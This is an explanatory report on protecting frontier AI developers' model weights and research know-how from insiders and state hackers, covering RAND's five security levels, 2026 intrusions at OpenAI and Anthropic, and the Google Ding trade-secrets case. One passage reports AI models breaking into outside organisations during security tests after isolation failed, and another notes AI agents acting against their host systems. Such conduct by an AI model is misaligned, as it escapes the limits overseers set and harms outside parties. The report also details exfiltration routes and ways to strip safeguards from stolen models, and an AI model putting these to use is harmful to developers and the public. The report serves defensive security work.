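# Government support for protecting frontier AI developers and their model weights from insiders and hackers

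## What AI developers need to protect, and from whom

Frontier AI developers are companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, that train AI models at or near the highest capability available. Foreign states, criminals, rivals and some of their own staff may try to steal or sabotage their files and know-how. Most of these companies are American, and parts of the US government, including its defence and intelligence agencies, have begun to help protect them. People disagree about how large a role those agencies should play.

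### Model weights

A developer's most valuable file is the one that holds a model's weights. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit, defines weights as the mathematical parameters that allow a model to process inputs and generate outputs. Training adjusts these numbers repeatedly against examples until the outputs are good. A large language model has trillions of them, according to Mint's *Hackers used Anthropic’s Claude to break into OpenAI*, a Wall Street Journal story from September 2026. Once training ends, most of what the company paid for is in that file, and anyone with the file and enough computers can run the model.

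Leading models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to develop, and OpenAI and Anthropic each expect to seek a stock-market valuation above $1 trillion. But a model is data, so copying it costs almost nothing. The copy works as well as the original, and the owner may not notice the theft because the original stays in place.

A developer can't keep its model weights offline, because the servers that use them to answer customers have to communicate with the outside world. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) assumes an attacker who already controls such a server and can read the weights unencrypted. The attacker still has to send a very large amount of data out of the data centre over the network, which gives the defender a chance to slow or detect the transfer. The paper also assumes that part of a model is worth far less than the whole, so interrupting the transfer may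 be enough to defeat the theft. An insider who can plug a drive into the machine can copy the weights without using the network.

A thief who gets the whole file can run the model without an account or the developer watching, and can remove its safeguards. The evidence for this comes from open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to download. Bengio and colleagues list several ways users have removed these models' safeguards: retraining on harmful examples, deleting the code that blocks harmful uses, and undoing earlier safety training. The same methods should work on a stolen closed model, which on average is more capable than an open one. The thief can also train the model further for their own purposes, and having a private copy makes it easier to look for flaws in similar models still in service.

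Filtering harmful material out of the training data still gives some protection after a model is stolen, because the model never learned that material. Bengio and colleagues cite research in which filtering worked ten times better against hostile retraining than defences added afterwards. Filtering may also weaken some of the model's useful abilities.

In practice, no one can recall leaked model weights. A hosting site can take down a published copy, which deters casual users, but it cannot delete copies on people's own disks.

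A thief who steals a model still lacks much of what its developer has, starting with computing power. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, from December 2026, reports that the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and that China's best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. A shortage of chips limits how many people a stolen model can serve, but that matters less to an intelligence service that wants the model for a few hundred operators. The thief also doesn't get the developer's research staff, fixes or next model, so the stolen model becomes outdated. If Chinese companies would reach the same scores by themselves in about half a year, theft saves them about that much time, though a model with serious hacking ability could do much damage in the meantime.

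### Know-how, data and the systems around them

Algorithmic insights, meaning the methods, code and experimental results behind a model, are a separate target for theft from the model's weights. Outsiders cannot simply read the training code or datasets off the weights, and companies that publish weights usually withhold both.

In a July 2026 intrusion, researchers from Hacktron, a security company, gained a way to read OpenAI's private code repository. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository holds the company's algorithmic secrets but, as far as they know, no weights. Whether it is worse to lose weights or this kind of know-how depends on the thief. A group with few chips and no research team can do more with weights, which work as they are. A well-equipped competitor may prefer the know-how, because it carries over into later models. Know-how is also harder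 to guard, since employees carry some of it in their heads.

Developers also need to protect their training data, which is costly to collect and can be corrupted as well as copied. They need to protect their development infrastructure too, including the computing clusters, code repositories, staff accounts and internal tools they use to build models. Even ordinary office systems need protection. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* recounts how a start-up named Cathedral got into Anthropic's sales, human-resources and IT systems in October 2026 through other companies' business software. According to Anthropic, the intruders reached neither source code nor weights. They did see salary information and internal messages, which a spy would want when deciding which employee to approach.

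(Distillation, the training of one model on another's answers, needs no break-in; Kelley (2026), in *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*, reported a joint American warning about it.)

Sabotage, unlike theft, changes or destroys what a developer has. An attacker might corrupt training data, damage a data centre, or insert hidden code that later gives an outsider control of the model. Bengio and colleagues call secret interference like the hidden code "tampering". Theft and sabotage call for different defences. Limits on outgoing traffic can slow down a thief with a huge file, but they do little against a saboteur, who may need to alter only a few lines. At OpenAI, the Hacktron team could propose changes to the code as well as read it. To prove their access, they suggested one harmless edit to a documentation file, which OpenAI did not accept. A saboteur with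 the same access would still have had to get a change through review, and that protection depends on how well the reviewer spots harmful changes.

### The attackers, from least to most capable

Lone hackers and small teams are at the bottom, with little money and no protection from the law, but they can do more than they used to. Hacktron's break-in took three people less than three days with the help of Anthropic's Claude models. One of them, Mohan Pedhapati, estimates in CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* that he would have needed two to three months alone. He is a veteran who has found holes in Apple's and Google's systems, so the case shows that AI can speed up experts more than it shows that AI can give amateurs the same skills.

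Criminal groups also have money, a division of labour and a market for tools. The security firm ThreatDown told the Journal that illicit access to the kind of specialised AI account Hacktron used sells for as little as $800. Criminals mostly want something they can sell or hold to ransom, and they could do either with a model's weights.

Competitors come next, more because they have the chips and researchers to use what they get than because they are good at breaking in. The public disputes concern people who changed jobs. xAI sued an engineer who went to OpenAI, and OpenAI and Apple have been in litigation over similar claims about confidential files. Fear of legal action deters established companies more than it deters foreign intelligence services.

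Even a state without elite hackers can recruit insiders, because it has an intelligence service, money, and leverage over its citizens abroad or their relatives at home. In 2022 a US court convicted Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, of spying for Saudi Arabia. Prosecutors said he had passed on private data about the kingdom's critics in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

The leading cyber powers, of which China gets the most attention in American discussion, can combine software flaws nobody else knows of, tampering with equipment before delivery, recruited staff and physical access, and can spend years on an attack. Research cited by Bengio and colleagues indicates that AI data centres may be unable to withstand them. Gupta's *OpenAI and Anthropic systems vulnerable to Chinese and other government hackers* summarises a December 2026 Financial Times report that the two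 companies can deter criminals but perhaps not a capable state, judged by a five-level scale from the research organisation RAND. Reuters could not verify that report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. The companies seem to take the threat seriously, and Constantin's *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (2026) reports that they have been recruiting from the intelligence agencies.

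Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also ask developers to plan for AI agents that act against the systems they run on, a kind of attacker that does not fit anywhere on this ladder. Their research agenda, *AI Security Priorities*, is based on interviews and a workshop with security experts.

### Four kinds of insider

All of these attackers benefit from having an insider, someone who already has legitimate access. Malicious insiders choose to steal or sabotage for money, out of resentment or from conviction. Coerced insiders act unwillingly, under threat. Deceived insiders do not know that a new friend or an urgent email is part of an attacker's operation. Planted insiders took the job on another party's behalf.

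OpenAI's staff training covers several of these, according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. In one scenario, a spy with a child befriends an employee at a San Francisco playground and asks about work. OpenAI also warns employees about offers of money, eavesdroppers in cafes and agents who use romance, and tells them to wipe whiteboards in case someone has compromised the cleaners.

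The distinctions matter because a safeguard against one kind of insider can be useless against another. A background check is most likely to catch a planted employee, but it tells the company little about someone who falls into debt or is blackmailed three years later. Aviv Nahum, who has a commercial interest because he runs a company that sells insider-risk software, makes a similar criticism in Mint, saying that firms verify a person's identity once and then trust what that person does. Training helps people who might otherwise be deceived. Restricting how much any one employee can reach works against all four kinds of insider, though it could slow research. Brianna Rosen, a former White House national security official whom Gupta quotes, includes tighter limits on staff access among the changes the companies need.

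It is often impossible to tell from outside which kind of insider a case involves. In autumn 2026, federal authorities arrested a Saudi employee of OpenAI and charged him with trying to record audio through a device behind a television in a company conference room. His lawyer called the allegations "wholly out of character" and noted that he was charged under a recording statute. Prosecutors had not charged him with stealing trade secrets or acting for a foreign government.

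### Has anyone stolen a frontier model?

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025, though they noted other breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. No confirmed case seems to have come to light by early December 2026 either, and neither Hacktron nor Cathedral is known to have reached any weights. Know-how has been stolen, however. In January 2026, a US court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for China's benefit.

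The lack of public reports of such a theft is decent evidence that no thief has posted a leading closed model for download, since that would attract attention at once. It is much weaker evidence that nobody has stolen one quietly. Copying a file leaves the original in place, a company approaching a stock-market listing has little incentive to announce a theft, and a state that held a rival's model would gain most by using it in secret. Investigators may also know of cases that they cannot discuss.

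In both intrusions of 2026, the intruders reported themselves to the company, which an intelligence service would not have done. Anthropic says its monitoring had already flagged some of Cathedral's activity, but the monitoring may have missed the rest, and Anthropic also accused Cathedral of not disclosing the full extent of what it had done. The record is therefore not enough to estimate the rate of theft or to establish that present defences work against the most capable attackers, because outsiders don't know how often those attackers have tried.

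### The American agencies

The companies cannot see all of this threat for themselves, because governments hold classified intelligence about foreign hackers that private firms do not. Gekker and colleagues, some of whom work for a company that sells security testing to AI developers, add that state attackers exceed what any single company can handle. Six US bodies have a part in the response:

- The National Security Agency (NSA) gathers foreign signals intelligence and protects the government's most sensitive systems, and its AI Security Center deals with the security of AI.
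- The Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) investigates espionage, hacking and the theft of trade secrets inside the United States.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which The Straits Times' *OpenAI says AI models went rogue during testing* describes as the US cyber defence agency, helps civilian agencies and private companies to prevent and recover from attacks.
- The Department of War, the name the government has used for the Department of Defense since September 2025, runs the armed forces and can write security requirements into its contracts with AI suppliers.
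- The Department of Energy runs the national laboratories, including those that design nuclear weapons, and has long experience of guarding secret research and large computers.
- The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which became CAISSI in 2026, tests AI models and works with developers on standards.

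## RAND's five security levels and where the leading companies stand

The five-level scale that the Financial Times used to judge OpenAI and Anthropic comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by RAND (2024). Some AI companies had already published policies that tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, including Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both from 2023. Such policies often named the attackers a model should be safe from, but not the security measures that would stop them. RAND tried to fill that gap by matching each class of attacker with a set of measures.

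The report covers only the theft of weights and leaves out sabotage, the theft of know-how and anything governments might do to help. RAND chose weights partly because a developer has a better chance of protecting them than most of its other assets. It helps that the file is large and that most people who work with a model never need to read the weights directly.

### How RAND built the scale

Most of the evidence is expert opinion. RAND's team interviewed 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at frontier AI companies, and four had worked at such companies. The rest came from government security agencies, the security industry and insider-threat research. The team also searched academic papers, government documents and news reports for real attacks.

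The team used this material to list 38 attack vectors, meaning methods that bring an attacker closer to the weights. These include phishing, exploiting unpatched software, bribery, tampering by suppliers and the military takeover of a data centre. The team included a method if it found a real case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method new but likely, or if several of them vouched for cases that are not public. Some of the methods are cheap. A $180 USB cable can give an attacker full remote control of a device.

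The experts then scored how feasible each method is for each of five classes of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). They assumed a single operation against an average technology company with ordinary defences. Most commented on fewer than half of the methods, and some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, so the final scores are the team's judgement of where opinion centred rather than averages. Where known cases contradicted an expert's claim that an attack was impossible, the team disregarded the claim.

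If an attack scored above 1 for a class of attacker, RAND put the defence against it in the level meant to stop that class. The team then revised the levels with the experts, mainly to add backup layers in case one defence fails. Eight of the 38 attack methods were feasible for states but not for the three weaker classes, so a company that has planned only for criminals may have no defence against those eight.

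### The five levels

Each level should stop the class of attacker with the same number, and a company has to keep all the measures from the levels below.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources of such an attack | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Multifactor login; encrypted weights; a log of who opens them |
| SL2 | Professionals looking for easy targets | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; hardware security keys; outside penetration tests |
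| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced people, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | No direct reading of the weights; two-person approval of sensitive code; regular staff screening |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading intelligence services | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million, plus the powers of a state | Isolated storage; limits on outgoing data built into hardware; protection of weights while in use |
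| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervision of everyone with access; safeguards equal to those for top-secret intelligence |

The first two levels mostly require ordinary good practice, applied without gaps. At SL3 the company has to assume that attackers already have some unexpected access, because they work there or know of a flaw that nobody else has found. It also has to check its suppliers, including those that provide its air conditioning. At SL4 it stops trusting software and general-purpose hardware at the most critical points and builds the protection into special hardware. It also vets its investors, since a state can gain influence by investing. The number of independent layers of defence rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

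SL4 and SL5 differ in how high a priority the attacking state places on stealing the model. The leading cyber powers can each run more than 100 operations a year of the kind SL4 should stop, but only a handful of the kind SL5 is meant to stop. A company at SL4 could therefore expect to withstand routine espionage but still lose its weights to a state that made them one of its few top priorities. RAND is also more cautious about SL5. It says the first four levels should "likely thwart" their attackers, but that a company at SL5 "could plausibly" claim it would stop most of the attackers that level is meant for.

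RAND wrote in 2024 that no one could yet reach SL5, and that doing so would probably require help from the national security agencies. A separate project, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, has since begun to turn the idea into requirements for data centres. At SL5, security takes priority over keeping the service running, so engineers could not connect an outside device to the isolated network even to fix an urgent fault.

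The easiest route to a company's weights determines its security level, so strength in one area cannot make up for weakness in another. Good network security does not stop a bribed employee from stealing the weights, and an attacker who can steal a poorly protected extra copy does not need to get past the protection around the main one.

### An engineer with access to the weights

The case of an engineer whose job involves the weights shows how the levels differ in practice.

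At SL1, an engineer on the right team can open the model weights file. The system logs which account opened it and when, and the company trusts employees to keep sensitive data on company devices and networks. The log would help investigators after a theft, but it would not stop a disloyal engineer from copying the weights to a laptop and taking them home.

At SL2, the weights stay on servers, and the company either blocks stray copies or regularly searches its network for them. The engineer has to use a hardware key for each sensitive action, or at least whenever about a minute has passed since the last check. Nobody can edit the log. But the whole development team may have access to the weights, and researchers may copy them to another company server. These measures protect better against a hacker who has stolen the engineer's password than against the engineer. RAND says that SL2 does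 not cover insiders and that they are among the biggest risks for a company at that level.

The largest change comes at SL3, where even an authorised engineer can no longer read the weights directly. The company can give engineers a narrow piece of software that takes in text and returns only the model's answer, with a few extra functions for trusted researchers who train the model further. The security team has to check this software carefully, because a function that returns a single weight would let an engineer copy the whole model by calling it repeatedly. The company can also let engineers run any code they like on a protected server that lets very little data out. Engineers who need complete freedom can work in a room with an isolated network, where no electronic storage may enter or leave.

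At this level, RAND also allows at most 100 people to run their own code on the server with limited output, 50 to use the isolated network, and 20 to make copies. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve any copy of the full weights.

As example limits on outgoing data, RAND suggests keeping total output per year below 1 percent of the size of the weights and limiting each approved researcher to one gigabyte a month. At that rate, one researcher would need more than 80 years to smuggle out a one-terabyte model. But a thief may not need the whole file. A version that keeps only four bits of each weight can still perform decently, and a quarter of some models might be enough to be dangerous. RAND therefore advises companies to assume that the useful part is at most a tenth of the file, which cuts the time to about eight years.

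That is still a strong defence against one disloyal researcher, but it is much weaker against an intruder who controls many accounts. RAND suggests giving quotas to perhaps 50 accounts, and someone who had taken over all of them could remove a tenth of a one-terabyte model in two months. To prevent that, the company would also have to enforce the overall 1 percent limit or notice the intruder in time.

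SL3 also adds measures aimed at employees. The company runs background checks on all of them and screens those with access to the weights every six months. It tells staff that it monitors their use of the weights, in the hope of deterring misuse, and teaches them to report worrying behaviour. Some evidence suggests that reporting is useful. In a US Defense Department study of employees convicted of exfiltration, people had noticed concerning behaviour or changes before the arrest in almost 40 percent of cases.

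At SL4, hardware enforces the limit on outgoing data, so an engineer cannot remove it by changing the software. The company also bans devices near the machines, occasionally tests employees' integrity, and uses confidential computing, in which the processor protects data even while working on it. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network except where the company needs them to serve customers. Engineers can access the weights only under supervision, and the rules on moving data should stop even approved staff from carrying large amounts out of the room.

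These security measures make research harder. Popular tools for finding faults in a model, or for studying how it works inside, need full access to the weights and so do not meet SL3. The experts disagreed sharply over how many people should have that access. Some insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number falls to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified. They were just as divided over limits on outgoing data, which some considered very useful and nearly painless and others considered both useless and harmful to legitimate work. Better software interfaces would ease the dispute over access, since researchers who can do their work without reading the weights do not need access to them.

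### The same scale for know-how

A second RAND report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), extends the scale to algorithmic insights, which need different protection from weights. It keeps the five classes of attacker and defines five matching insight security levels, ISL1 to ISL5, which add to the measures for weights. These insights are valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a given level of performance.

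A valuable idea may fit into a few sentences, so stealing it doesn't require a large data transfer that could be detected. Participants in the study thought that even an idea as important as the attention mechanism of the transformer, the design behind most language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party. Ideas are also spread across code, slides and messages, and many employees need them for their work. Outsiders can sometimes work out an idea by watching how a product behaves.

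Brass-Gershovich and colleagues held a workshop with 20 experts in May 2025, ten of whom contributed remotely, and followed it with interviews. They list 44 attack methods. Six are new to the scale, including looking over someone's shoulder, drawing information out of employees in conversation, and the risk from former staff. The experts worried most about human sources. They also judged several methods feasible even for amateurs, such as using exposed passwords or badly configured systems, because these depend more on the defender's mistakes than on the attacker's skill. A company's own AI tools can also cause leaks, for example if a coding assistant with wide access reveals restricted work to an employee who should not see it.

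The main remedy is to divide knowledge into compartments so that few people know everything. ISL1 adds little to the measures for weights beyond better detection of intruders. At ISL2, teams share sensitive research only with those who need it, use encrypted channels and follow a set procedure when someone leaves. ISL3 makes the compartments formal, with lists of authorised people, codewords and separate confidentiality agreements. It also bans personal devices and removable storage for AI research and adds software that monitors staff for unusual behaviour.

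At ISL4, encryption separates the compartments, and sensitive work takes place in rooms shielded against sound and radio signals. Staff must report relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel and take compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in may notice something odd. The company may also plant false information to trace leaks. ISL5 requires security clearances or an equivalent check, forbids remote work on the protected insights, and bars anyone from working in more than one of the most sensitive compartments. It also includes on-site living quarters.

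These restrictions would especially hurt AI research, which often advances by combining ideas from different areas. A company may reasonably choose a lower level for its know-how than for its weights, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of SL4 for weights with ISL2 for insights. A spy on the staff could then learn how to build the company's next model comparatively easily, even though a state would find it hard to copy the current one.

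Compartments would limit what such a spy could take even if the company never discovered the spy, whereas background checks fail completely if the planted employee passes. The drawbacks of compartments are harder to estimate, because only one participant in the study had expertise in AI research. Participants disagreed about expensive physical measures such as soundproof rooms. Those from the intelligence world mostly thought them essential against states, while some from ordinary cybersecurity doubted that they were necessary or worth the money. The intelligence participants may know of attacks that the cybersecurity participants have never seen, but if so, the evidence is secret.

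### Where OpenAI and Anthropic stand

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3. According to Daily Sabah, the rating came from two people familiar with the matter, Reuters could not verify it, and neither company immediately answered Reuters' questions. Without the underlying assessments, outsiders cannot tell who assessed the companies or how strictly the assessors applied the scale.

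Brianna Rosen, the former White House official, has studied the companies' security practices, and Gupta quotes her as saying that the companies are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Even a small shortfall matters because SL3 is the first level that covers insiders, so a company just below it may keep out most criminals and still be open to theft by its own staff.

Anthropic gave a similar assessment in a risk report from August 2026, acknowledging that its protections were not sufficient against sophisticated insiders or against state hackers using advanced methods. The company was spending money on better protection, but in its view none of the leading developers was yet secure enough. A company has little reason to invent weaknesses in its own security, so the admission is better evidence about Anthropic than an anonymous rating is. The report is weaker evidence about OpenAI, because Anthropic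 cannot inspect OpenAI's systems and benefits if customers believe that no competitor does better.

Anthropic responded to the criticism by saying that it had invested significantly in protecting its weights and that the problem required continued cooperation between companies and governments. Rosen wants the government to give the companies classified threat assessments and specialist expertise. She also thinks the companies need to isolate systems from outside networks and control their suppliers more tightly, and accepts that this could slow their work on AI models. Anne Neuberger, who once led intelligence operations at the NSA, places more responsibility on the companies, which she says "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

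The models' new capabilities make the rating more important. US officials had disclosed that software developed by the two companies could break some of the encryption that protects banks, communications and national security information. The NSA and other officials said the risk was not immediate or widespread. Even so, a state that learned of such a capability would have more reason to make stealing the models a top priority, and defending against that would require security closer to SL5 than to SL4.

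Both companies also had trouble with isolation in 2026. Gallagher, Manson and Robertson describe in *Anthropic, OpenAI cyber failures raise concerns over US national security* how models from each company broke into outside organisations during security tests. Anthropic had meant to run its tests without internet access, but an error left a handful of them connected. The breaches went back to April, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it audited its tests after OpenAI made a similar disclosure. Ciaran Martin, a former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, said many security professionals would see this as "sloppy". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said that his company might change the pace of its work to improve safety.

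These failures did not involve stolen weights, and a company may guard its weights more carefully than its test systems. But SL4 and SL5 depend on isolated systems, and that protection is lost if a configuration error breaks the isolation and nobody notices for months.

### Limits of the scale

RAND expects security teams to adapt its levels to their own systems. It does not present them as a complete standard or as compliance rules, so a company below SL3 has not broken any RAND rule. The levels also do not specify how much security a particular model needs, so judging whether SL3 is too low requires a separate assessment of the model's dangers and likely attackers.

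The experts largely agreed on SL1 and SL2, differed over details at SL3, and disagreed most about the top levels, which matter most for defending against states. Some believed that the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others believed that no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. Public evidence cannot settle this disagreement. Many national security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the top state attacks they knew of had never become public, and RAND warns that its scores may therefore underestimate the threat.

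Its experts also found it easier to agree on which measures belong in a level than on which ones contribute most to security. This makes "just below SL3" hard to interpret. A company at that point might have every important measure and lack some paperwork, or it might have nearly every measure but no limit on who can copy the weights.

Companies mostly grade themselves, and neither OpenAI nor Anthropic appears to have published a full outside audit against the scale. An auditor could check many of the measures fairly easily. SL3, for example, requires critical updates to be installed on staff devices within two days and caps the number of people who may copy the weights. An auditor would find it much harder to establish that a system would stop a criminal syndicate, which is what SL3 is supposed to mean. Companies have a fair reason to keep the details of their defences private, but they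 could publish an audit's date and overall finding without giving attackers much help.

Some of the people who helped develop the scale have a financial interest in it. Nearly half of those interviewed worked for the companies that would have to pay for the measures. They know the systems best, but they may also be quick to call a costly measure excessive. Dan Lahav, a co-author, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, as Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* notes. Such companies gain when developers buy more security. These interests could bias the scale in opposite directions, but neither shows that a particular measure is wrong.

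The scores are also from 2024, and AI has since changed what a small team can do. Hacktron's three researchers, who were unusually skilled, got into OpenAI's code repository with Claude's help. They needed less working time than the several weeks RAND allows a single professional in its second class of attacker. If this speed becomes common, attackers will be able to do more with a given budget than the experts assumed, and each level will stop fewer of them. Defenders can use the same models to find their own flaws first, so the overall effect is uncertain until someone repeats the scoring.

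## The Google trade-secrets case: theft by an employee

Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied about 14,000 pages of the company's confidential documents in 2022 and 2023 without having to break into anything. In January 2026, a jury convicted him of stealing AI trade secrets and of doing so to benefit China. The judge threw out the part about China seven months later, and Ding is appealing the rest of the verdict. The case is unusually well documented because prosecutors described Google's security measures in public court papers, and Google's security staff explained at the trial why those measures hadn't detected him.

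### What Ding took

Google hired Ding in 2019 to work on the software that runs its AI data centres. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), his job gave him authorised access to confidential information about the hardware, the software and the models they supported. The indictment alleges that he made his first upload to a personal account on 21 May 2022 and the last of the main series on 2 May 2023.

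The files concerned the hardware and software for training and running AI models. Prosecutors sorted the trade secrets into seven categories. Three covered Google's own AI chip, the Tensor Processing Unit (TPU), including its internal design, the machines built around it and the software that lets thousands of TPUs work together. Two covered Google's systems for graphics processing units (GPUs), the AI chips it buys from another company, and two covered a network card that moves data quickly between machines. None of the categories included model weights, so nobody could have used the files to run Gemini, Google's language model, but they would have interested someone who wanted to build a large AI data centre.

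The number of files that prosecutors alleged were stolen grew as the case went on. It was more than 500 in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2024) and more than 1,000 a year later. By the trial it had reached 1,255 documents, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s AI secrets case*. Prosecutors claimed that 105 of these contained trade secrets.

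Ding pasted text and screenshots from Google's internal website into the Notes app on his work laptop, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded them to his own Google account. His lawyers said these were personal notes to help him remember his work. The Wire China reported in a February 2026 account of the trial that he had taken notes since his first day, including a summary of a self-help book.

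It is uncertain how much the files would have helped a competitor. Steve Novak, an expert witness for the defence, thought it very implausible that anyone could replicate Google's system, or parts of it, from the 105 documents. A Chinese company that had interviewed Ding told his recruiter that Google built most of its infrastructure itself and that Google's engineers might not adapt well elsewhere. But a competitor can learn from design documents without copying the system, for example by avoiding approaches that Google tried and dropped.

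### His companies in China

Ding began talking to a recruiter in China in August 2020. The recruiter eventually introduced him to Rongshu, a young Beijing technology company. Ding had a video call with its chairman in May 2022, the month the uploads began, and in June Rongshu offered him the job of chief technology officer at about $14,800 a month. He was in China from late October 2022 to late March 2023 and joined meetings there to raise money for the company.

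In August 2022 the chairman asked Ding to tell Rongshu's software team about Google's internal website. Ding replied that once a person had left a job, confidentiality rules covered the documents but not the knowledge. The law lets engineers take their general skills to a new employer, but Ding still worked at Google and was also copying its documents.

He resigned from Rongshu in April 2023 and founded his own company, Zhisuan, to sell software that makes thousands of AI chips work as one computer. MiraclePlus, a Chinese start-up programme, accepted Zhisuan and took a 7 percent stake. Prosecutors alleged that he got in partly by deception. They told the jury that his demonstration video showed Google's technology and that he had set up a fake email account to give himself a reference in the name of a Google vice president who had never met him.

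In November 2023, Ding presented Zhisuan to investors in Beijing while still employed by Google. Zhisuan wrote in a document that "we just need to replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Ding had also met a state-owned company and officials of a government-backed industrial zone, and around December he applied to a Shanghai programme that recruits people with foreign expertise. He did not tell Google about either company.

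### How Google found out

Google's monitoring caught Ding once. On 2 December 2023, while in China, he uploaded more files from the company network to a second personal account. The Wire China reports that there were 66 files and that some held information about Google employees, which made the security team suspect that he planned to leave and take colleagues with him. Bradley Fuller, a senior investigator, questioned him by video on 8 December. Ding said he had uploaded the files as evidence of his work, and that he had no other job and was not looking for one. He signed a statement that he had deleted everything, and Fuller closed the case.

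Ding resigned on 26 December. Two days later, someone outside Google, whose identity is not publicly known, told the company about his presentation in Beijing. Google suspended his network access within an hour and searched his past activity, which revealed the uploads from 2022 and 2023. Google had detected the small December batch itself but found the other 14,000 pages only because of the tip, although The Next Web's *Ex-Google engineer’s espionage convictions overturned, theft convictions stand* credits the company with detecting the theft.

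### Which controls failed

Google had restricted access to the documents. Prosecutors said that only employees whose duties related to the subject could open the trade secrets, and that Ding could not open some documents he tried to view after resigning. Lora Krsulich, one of Ding's lawyers, told the jury that prosecutors still had to prove that each alleged trade secret was in fact secret and protected, The Wire China reported. Even a strict version of the access rule would have given Ding much of the material, because he worked on these systems. Dividing the material into smaller compartments might have reduced how much he could collect.

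Google also monitored copying, but failed to catch Ding's for more than a year. Its software checked for clues such as a document's author or the internal folder it came from. Matt Linton, a member of the security team, testified that Ding's copying and pasting removed those clues. The software that tracks uploads and downloads also recorded six million events a day, which made the copying harder to detect.

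A limit on outgoing data, which RAND recommends for model weights, would probably not have stopped him either. If each page took up half a megabyte, he removed about 7 gigabytes in a year. That is roughly 600 megabytes a month, within RAND's example allowance of one gigabyte.

Google's easiest chance to stop Ding came on 8 December. It already had the logs it would use to expose him three weeks later, but it had not searched them for earlier uploads. Google would have caught him then if it had required a search of a person's past year of activity after any confirmed upload of confidential files. That search would have been far easier than picking him out of millions of daily events, because the investigators already had his name.

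Google relied mostly on employees' honesty to learn about outside work. Ding's contract barred him from business that conflicted with Google's, and Fuller asked him whether he had another job. By then MiraclePlus had published an account of the presentation that included Ding's name and his claims about Google. An online search might have found it. But routinely looking into all employees' private lives would damage their trust in the company, and many people with side projects do nothing wrong.

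Google had an automatic alert for cases in which an employee's badge and computer appeared in different places. But when Ding's intern scanned his badge at the office on 4, 6 and 8 December, while he was in China, Google failed to notice the mismatch with his laptop's location. It learned of the scans only when investigators watched footage from the entrance cameras. The intern testified that Ding had not told her why he was going to China, and that employees often swiped badges for one another after Google required them to return to the office. This practice would have made the alert less useful, since many mismatches would have had an innocent cause.

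On the last of those days, Fuller spoke to Ding by video. It was 1am in China, the room was dark, and Fuller thought Ding was not in the office. He could have checked this against the badge record.

Nicholas Eftimiades, a former Defense Intelligence Agency official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, called Google's work on insider threats in this case "horrific". That criticism seems fair for the investigation of 8 December but harsher on the monitoring, since Google had to find one engineer's notes among those of a very large workforce.

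### The charges and the verdict

In March 2024, prosecutors charged Ding with four counts of trade-secret theft. In February 2025, they raised this to seven, one for each category of trade secret, and added seven counts of economic espionage. To prove theft, prosecutors must show that he meant to benefit someone other than the owner and knew that he would harm the owner. To prove economic espionage, they must show that he intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body tied to it. Each theft count carries a maximum sentence of 10 years, and each espionage count carries a maximum of 15.

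Ding argued before the trial that espionage requires a foreign government to have sponsored or coordinated the theft. Courthouse News reported that Judge Vince Chhabria rejected this argument because the statute contains no such requirement. But in April 2025 the judge said he "can't shake the feeling" that prosecutors would not have brought the case if it had involved a different country, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. The Justice Department had ended its China Initiative, a programme against economic espionage, in 2022 after a series of mostly failed prosecutions of academics of Chinese origin.

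The jury found Ding guilty on all 14 counts after about three hours. In June 2026, Chhabria refused to overturn the theft convictions or order a new trial, but left the espionage counts for later. He found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding had meant to benefit himself and Zhisuan, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

Those counts failed because of timing. Prosecutors had placed the thefts between May 2022 and April 2023, but their evidence of dealings with Chinese state bodies began in September 2023. They argued that Ding had planned to work with such bodies from the start, and noted that he had downloaded the documents to his own laptop in December 2023, when his interest in state customers was clear. Chhabria replied that they had never presented that download to the jury as a theft.

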